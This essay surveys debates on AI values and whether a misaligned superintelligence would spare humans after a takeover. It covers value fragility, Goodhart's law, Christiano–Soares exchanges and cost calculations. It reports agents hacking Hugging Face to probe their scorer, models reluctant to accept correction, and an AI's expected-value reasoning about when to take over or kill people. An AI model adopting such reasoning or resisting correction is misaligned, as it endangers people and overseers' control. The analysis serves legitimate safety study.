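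This is stronger evidence than finding text about villains in old web pages, because the researchers changed the training text and observed the result. But their models were small by current standards, and a higher test score doesn't establish that a model cares about people. The result does give developers another way to influence a model's values, before they start training it with rewards. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger has suggested that such text could become a more harmful influence when models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because people have written even darker things about those.

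Traits can also pass from one model to another through text that seems meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest, which could make that model misaligned too. If AIs produce much of the training data for their successors, filtering out bad content may not stop bad values from being passed on.

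### A steady wrong goal or a mess

An AI that makes mistakes may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not be consistently pursuing anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two by giving a model the same task many times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its mean squared error is the same. The first looks like a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and the second like one that is prone to accidents.

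The paper takes its name from the hot mess theory, which holds that as minds become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less well. The paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

That result and Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more coherent preferences could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 8, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The large model has less of both, but variance makes up two-thirds of its error, compared with half of the small model's. The large model could also rank outcomes very consistently and still make erratic mistakes when it tries to bring them about.

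If this pattern holds for powerful AIs, it is some comfort to people who fear an AI that pursues a single inhuman goal for years. But an AI could still do enormous damage by accident. And errors on tests with known answers are failures at an assigned task, so they may reveal little about what an AI would choose to do without one.

The behaviour of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face seems more coherent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand the scorer, the system that graded their work. This fits the reward-related candidate goals quite well, though the agents may have wanted to understand the scorer either for its own sake or to get a better score. In either case, any concern they had for other people's property didn't stop them from carrying out the attack.

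### How the four views have fared

Yudkowsky and Soares say that theory had long predicted models that seek users' approval. The coin experiment supports their general point that training can instil a goal other than the intended one. But the bad behaviour in these experiments mostly looks human rather than alien, as Barnett and colleagues argued about earlier cases. For example, a model trained on insecure code suggests robbing banks, as a film villain might. We don't yet know whether a more capable AI would develop stranger drives.

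The evidence supports the argument from human data in one respect, because the text a model is trained on clearly influences its later values. Models also usually behave decently without anyone writing out a full theory of decency. But human writing also contains villains, and training on a few thousand examples could make a model behave like them. The experiments give stronger support to the claim that a model's values will be recognisably human than to the claim that they will be good for humans.

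The strongest apparent evidence for convergence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more, even when different companies made the models. But they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, and nobody has compared equally capable models trained on entirely different writing. The shared values also don't look much like the product of superior moral insight if they include reluctance to accept correction.

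Listing candidate goals and asking which ones training favours has worked best as a way to explain results. Once the coin moves around during training, running right earns less reward than going for the coin, so the behavioural selection model predicts that training will weaken the tendency to run right. But it doesn't predict that a network will prefer yellow things to diagonal ones, because both preferences earned the same reward. Li and colleagues did better at prediction, since they could use the language model from before fine-tuning to estimate which questions would bring out bad answers afterwards. Forecasters would need a similar method that predicts goals and works for AIs nobody has built yet.

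### Why a more capable AI might be different

None of these experiments gave a model a real chance to take power, and a good result is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test. A more capable AI could hide its goal from researchers, which the network in CoinRun couldn't do because it had no concept of them.

Much of this evidence also comes from conversations with chatbots. In Anthropic's study, the misbehaviour that remained after safety training was on agentic tasks, so values measured in conversation may be a poor guide to those of an AI that mostly works on its own.

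The experiments also mostly test models that have had little opportunity to think about their own values. If a more capable AI worked out how to reconcile its competing drives, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, an earlier survey of its preferences might not reveal which ones it would endorse. A current model might show weak preferences for human wellbeing and for its own, each measured at only a few percentage points, but if an AI could rewrite itself, it could matter a great deal which of the two it gave up.

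## Whether a little concern for humans would be enough

A weak preference for human wellbeing might save us if an AI could satisfy it using almost none of its resources. In that case, the values that leave no place for humans would mostly be hostile ones and ones with no concern for people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares think the concern would have to be of exactly the right kind. If they are right, far more of the values an AI could have would leave no place for humans, including many that sound humane.

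### When one value is missing

In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly every human value except our dislike of repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants all the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery and found the perfect lover, though it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them.

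Yudkowsky concludes that value is fragile. Human values have many components, and he thinks a future that lacked even one of several crucial components would be worth practically nothing.

A component can also be more complicated than it sounds. Yudkowsky observes in *In Praise of Boredom* that playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be boring even if the pixels changed colour slightly each time. Yet nobody gets bored because the laws of physics stay the same. An AI might want novelty but be satisfied by trivial changes, such as new colours.

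Some people don't share Yudkowsky's intuitions about these cases. Carlsmith has friends who would be quite happy with a universe that repeated the best experience forever. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that the minds in the examples differ from ours in very specific ways. Removing a value completely is different from getting its strength slightly wrong. For example, a mind that got bored half as easily as we do would presumably still try something new now and then.

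The examples also concern how good the future would be, which is a different question from whether it would contain people. For instance, a mind that replayed one perfect day forever might include people in that day.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't expect anyone to build an AI that lacks only a taste for novelty, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost surely add that too. They also don't think developers would have to list every human value. In theory, an AI could have the goal of doing what people mean, or what they would mean if they were wiser, and work out the details itself. But it would still need the right idea of who "people" are and what they are trying to do, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no realistic way to instil that with current methods.

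### Goodhart's law at the extremes

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it their target. If inspectors judge schools by exam results, teachers may train pupils to pass exams rather than to understand the subject.

In a more extreme version that Carlsmith describes, an AI's values agree fairly well with ours about everything people can bring about today. But a superintelligence could choose from a far wider range of outcomes, and over that range the two sets of values might be almost unrelated. The outcome the AI ranks highest might then be no better for us than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter would contain nothing we care about.

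He borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share the same track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take between those stations. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories likewise agree that it is wrong to steal from the poor, but Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism might tell us to fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might have us spend all our time singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

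Carlsmith doesn't consider this a proof that every small error is fatal. Somebody would still need to explain when slightly different values lead to very different outcomes, and some differences may never matter. For example, Thorstad's AI that slightly overvalues green tea might fill the galaxy with tea, but it would still want people there to drink it.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more precise result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several things and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one thing means less of another. Each thing has a lowest possible level. The person gives an AI a goal that covers some but not all of these things, and the AI keeps improving its score on that goal for as long as it can.

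Under these assumptions, everything the goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of the omitted things were still above its minimum, the AI could get a higher score by reducing it further and spending the freed resources on something in its goal.

Imagine a village with 100 units of water a day, which needs some for its crops (c) and some to drink (d). Its wellbeing is

W = ln c + ln d

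The villagers use 10 units of water for drinking and 10 for crops, and leave the other 80 in the ground. They then tell an AI to get as much water to the crops as possible, and forget to mention drinking.

| | Crops | Drinking | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI starts | 10 | 10 | 4.61 |
| It has used all the spare water | 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| It takes drinking water | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| It takes more | 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
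| It takes almost all of it | 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

At first the AI makes all the villagers better off. The missing part of its goal begins to hurt them only when the spare water runs out. After that, their wellbeing falls without limit, because it depends on ln d, which falls without limit as d approaches zero.

How much the person loses depends on how they value what the goal leaves out. If the village's wellbeing were c + d, it would rise from 20 to 100 and stay there however the AI divided the water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify the conditions under which an incomplete goal leads to unlimited losses, and some sets of human preferences may not meet them.

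The theorem also applies only to things the AI's goal leaves out entirely. An AI that cares slightly about human survival hasn't left it out, so the theorem doesn't imply that the AI would let us die. But if it cared about nothing else in our lives, it might give us no freedom and as little space as possible. So the theorem gives us more reason to worry about how well we would live under a partly caring AI than about whether we would survive.

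Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can do much better if they keep updating the AI's goal. The villagers, for example, would surely speak up when they got thirsty. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point about writing down a 12-digit phone number. You will probably get it wrong if you try to memorise the whole number first, but you can easily write each digit as you hear it and ask for corrections. Updating the goal in this way is reassuring only as long as the AI accepts corrections.

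### Whether people would be dangerous to one another

Carlsmith points out that the argument about extreme optimisation would also apply to any two people whose values differ slightly. He compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

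Even two classical utilitarians could have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might regard the universe the other would create as a waste. If you took this seriously enough, you would trust nobody else with the future, and you couldn't trust even yourself a week from now, because reading a book or falling in love could change your values by then.

Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he thinks a great many people would do much better with the universe than an AI that wanted paperclips. Perhaps people's values would become more alike if they thought about them for long enough, or perhaps their selfish wants would eventually be satisfied, leaving more room for generous ones. But he notes that nobody has shown either, and asks why developers couldn't also give an AI wants that can be fully satisfied.

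A reader of his essay added that every baby grows up with values a little different from ours, so the argument seems to imply that ordinary population growth is a disaster for the people already alive. An argument that implies this is probably flawed.

A defender of fragility could answer that people resemble one another far more than an AI will resemble them. That may be true, but it replaces the claim that small differences are fatal with a claim about how large the difference will be. It also implies that some imperfect values are good enough, so the dispute is about which ones.

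We haven't had to find out what most people would do with unlimited power, because laws and rivals restrain them. Carlsmith therefore sees AI risk as partly a problem about the balance of power. But a balance among several AIs wouldn't protect us if none of them cared about people and we had nothing to offer them.

### Why an AI might care a little

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, gave the best-known defence of the hopeful view in an exchange with Soares. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, but he objects to treating that outcome as nearly certain.

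Christiano defines kindness as caring at least slightly that whatever weak creatures exist get what they want. He thinks humans have this trait. We kill cows to get something we want, but not for arbitrarily small gains, and he believes humanity would give far more than a millionth of its resources to protect weaker creatures. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

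He also expects an AI to have many separate preferences. If each of n preferences independently has a chance q of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an AI has 1,000 preferences and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of including some kindness toward humans, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Training would put little pressure on the AI to lose a very small amount of kindness, since it would hardly affect the AI's performance.

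The formula applies equally to preferences we wouldn't like. An AI with 1,000 chances to acquire a kind preference also has 1,000 chances to acquire a wish to make people more symmetrical. If its preferences have a common origin, they aren't independent, so having more of them does less to raise the chance that one is kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that humans pick up many odd preferences. Their book describes aliens who care about the number of stones in a nest, and its supplement predicts that some reader will bring 41 stones home to prove a point. But they suspect that this tendency is peculiar to humans and may come from peer pressure and our tribal past. They also doubt that a small preference of this sort would survive once an AI started to reflect and modify itself.

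Christiano is right that Yudkowsky's explanations of human kindness don't make it look like a freak accident. If ten features of our history each made us a little kinder, other features could do the same for another kind of mind. Current AIs learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. That makes some concern for humans fairly likely, though we can't reliably estimate the probability.

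### What it would cost to spare us

The Sun shines in all directions, and only a tiny part of its light reaches the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is the Earth's radius. By the time the light gets here, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πD², where D is our distance from the Sun. The Earth's share is therefore

πR² ÷ 4πD² = (R ÷ 2D)²

The Earth's radius is about 6,371 km and its distance from the Sun is about 149.6 million km, so it receives roughly 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Christiano's exchange with Soares in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. On that scale, the same fraction of humanity's resources as the Earth's share of sunlight would be around $45,000 a year.

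The AI would gain even less from using living things as fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. If so, burning all life on Earth would give the AI as much energy as the Sun puts out in less than half a millisecond.

Soares replies that an AI with no concern for us doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, and can take both as long as it gets more energy from the biosphere than it spends collecting it. He is right about that AI, but the energy gained from the biosphere is so small that even a very weak wish to keep us alive could outweigh it.

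An AI may lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight, because if it wanted to expand through space as fast as possible, it would have to slow down to keep the Earth habitable. Christiano guesses that the delay would be nearer a month than a year, and that the AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. As a rough check, a month is one part in 120 billion of 10 billion years, which falls within that range.

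This assumes a patient AI. If an AI valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it nearly 1% of the value it expected, which is millions of times more than a billionth. An AI could also lose a lot by delaying if it were racing other AIs, since whichever expanded a few days sooner might end up with a much larger share. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

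Humans might also build another superintelligence. Suppose the first AI would then lose half of everything it had. Even if the chance of this were only one in a million, the expected loss would be one part in 2 million, about 1,100 times as much as the sunlight. The sunlight would matter as much only if the chance fell to around one in a billion.

Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill people than to guard against them forever. Christiano answers that a very powerful AI could make the risk negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems plausible if the AI already has machines everywhere that are better than anything we could build. An AI that had only just become strong enough to defeat us would be more vulnerable to us, and might kill a great many people before it judged itself secure.

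Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates an 85% chance that a misaligned AI in control would have some small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motivation would fail to protect us from industrial expansion. The chance that the motivation exists and is sufficient is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or around 70%. After accounting for other ways people could die, including the fighting during a takeover, the notes put the chance of extinction at about 25% and the expected death toll at about half of all people.

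One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the probability that the AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10% to 15%. Much of the disagreement about extinction comes from different estimates of this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

### What an AI could mean by giving people what they want

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a small amount of concern could easily be the wrong kind. An AI's preferences affect one another, as ours do. People who want to conserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they could, or at least give an anaesthetic to animals that parasites are eating alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to change us first.

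They then ask what an AI might do if it cared a little about "free people getting what they want". The table's first column gives their examples, which they don't intend as predictions. The other columns are rough judgments about how people would fare.

| What the AI does | Would people survive? | Would they live well? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish that anybody makes | Only until someone wishes for humanity's destruction | No |
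| Keeps people apart and gives each of them limited wishes | Yes | Only the most careful |
| Builds a small world and satisfies all our desires, including spiteful ones | Probably | Some might, but there would be a lot of cruelty |
| Governs us by the values of the 2020s forever | Yes | Many might, though moral progress would stop |
| Lets us change, but steers us towards its own tastes | Yes, at least at first | Less and less |
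| Counts nematode worms as people and builds a paradise for them | Perhaps not | Probably not |
| Moves our minds into a simulation and ignores us | Only if a digital copy counts as survival | Probably not, because the first to master the simulation becomes a permanent dictator |

People would survive for a long time in about half of these cases, so the list gives more reason to doubt that the future would be wonderful than to doubt that people would survive. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose the examples to illustrate how a kind-sounding wish could go wrong, so they aren't a random sample. An AI with a small concern for people might also leave us on Earth and let us run our own affairs.

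Christiano thinks ordinary kindness would rule out most terrible outcomes, because if we were trying to help some creatures and they hated what we were doing, most of us would stop and try something else. Soares replied that creatures like us might welcome each step and still end up somewhere they would have hated at the start. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would want to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted.

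Soares's worry is reasonable if an AI is determined to improve us. It is weaker if the AI leaves us alone, because we know people can live fairly well without anyone granting their wishes. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view during the exchange, finding it more plausible than he had before that an AI would keep people and alter them instead of killing them. That would still be a terrible result. If the AI changed us so much that nobody we would recognise was living well, its values would exclude humans even though it had kept us alive.

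Keeping people alive also takes fewer resources than giving them a good life. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take even less, and running digital copies of them might take about a trillionth. An AI with very weak concern for us might choose the shelter or the digital copies.

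### Limitless and limited goals

Everyone in this debate agrees that sparing humans would take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but not on whether a tiny amount of concern would lead an AI to give up that share. The answer depends on how much the AI values additional resources as it gets more of them.

Suppose an AI divides resources R between humans, who get h, and its own projects, which get p. It gives humans a weight of w, a very small number, and maximises

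w ln h + (1 − w) ln p

The logarithms mean each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The best choice is h = wR, so humans get a share equal to their weight. If the weight is one billionth and the AI has only the Sun's output to divide, humans get a little over twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Now suppose each extra unit is worth as much as the last, and the AI maximises

wh + (1 − w)p

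If w is less than a half, every unit does more good, by the AI's standards, when spent on its own projects, so humans get nothing. This AI gives humans the same weight, w, as the first one does, but its concern for them never affects how it acts.

An AI could also care about not killing people rather than about giving them resources. A reader of the Redwood Research notes imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing all 8 billion people would be as bad by its values as losing 8 million stars, so it wouldn't kill us to use the Sun. But if sparing us delayed its expansion and it lost a galaxy of 100 billion stars as a result, that loss would be 12,500 times as bad as killing us. The AI would therefore kill us to avoid the delay, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of what it could reach.

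This is the rapid swamping that Thorstad describes, and it is probably the best objection to Christiano. A small share of an enormous amount can still be enormous. Defenders of the hopeful view reply that real minds care about more than how matter ends up arranged. Even people with fairly utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. An AI that learned its values from human writing might share that reluctance, but one that developers had rewarded mainly for results might not.

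Some goals, such as getting a perfect score from a grader, need very few resources and so give an AI much less reason to expand. If an AI has both a goal like this and a limitless one, it will satisfy the limited goal early and use its remaining resources for the limitless one.

Limited goals also make a takeover less tempting. Suppose an AI would get 99% of what it wants by cooperating with people, 100% by taking over, and nothing if it tried to take over and failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. If cooperation would get it only 1% of what it wants, a chance slightly above 1% is enough. Developers would therefore have good reason to prefer an AI that is easy to satisfy, even if they weren't sure it cared about people.

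### Trade, and the possibility of being watched

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare us if someone else wanted it to. It might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping us alive. It might also suspect it is in a simulation. Christiano suggests that people who survived the arrival of AI elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then reward the ones that treat humans kindly.

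An AI that took this seriously would compare the expected reward with the cost:

chance of being watched × reward > cost of sparing humans

If an AI thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was in a simulation where it would be rewarded for sparing humans, and that the reward was worth a thousandth of everything it hoped to gain, the expected reward would be one billionth of that total. This is about twice what it would lose by leaving humans their sunlight. The expected reward would not be enough if the AI expected to lose more than that through delay or the risk of a rival.

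These arguments work only for an AI that cares about such rewards, and the observers might want something else from it. The aliens would have to care about humans in particular, even though they could spend the same resources creating a trillion other happy beings. They might also be satisfied with stored copies of our brains. Soares thinks an AI could plausibly save such copies to sell, but he points out that most people would still call this death.

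Trade and the fear of being watched may therefore give some indifferent AIs a reason to keep people alive, but they give us much less reason to expect good lives. How well we lived would depend on what the buyers or observers wanted, and on whether they could tell how the AI was treating us.

### What each kind of values would mean for people

The table assumes that the AI is powerful enough to do what it likes.

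| The AI's values | Would people survive? | Would they live well? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants people dead or miserable | No, or only to suffer | No |
| It is indifferent to people and has a limitless goal | Probably not, unless trade or fear of being watched gives it a reason to spare them | Unlikely |
| It is indifferent to people and has a limited goal | Possibly, if it doesn't see them as a threat | Possibly, if it leaves them and the Earth alone |
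| It cares slightly about people, but a limitless goal outweighs this whenever the two conflict | Only if sparing them costs less than their lives are worth to it | Unlikely |
| It always gives a small share of its resources to keeping people alive | Probably, if they live through the takeover | Not necessarily, because a shelter would be enough |
| It always gives a small share to what people would want for themselves | Probably, if they live through the takeover | Yes, though it would use nearly all of the universe for other things |
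| It cares about signs of human approval | Perhaps not, because it might prefer substitutes | No |
| It has human values with one important part missing | Probably, in some form | Depends on which part is missing |
| It wants a world without people but refuses to kill or coerce anyone | Yes, as long as it keeps to its rules | Possibly, if the rules also protect what people need to live |
| It cares about people as much as they would want it to | Yes | Yes |
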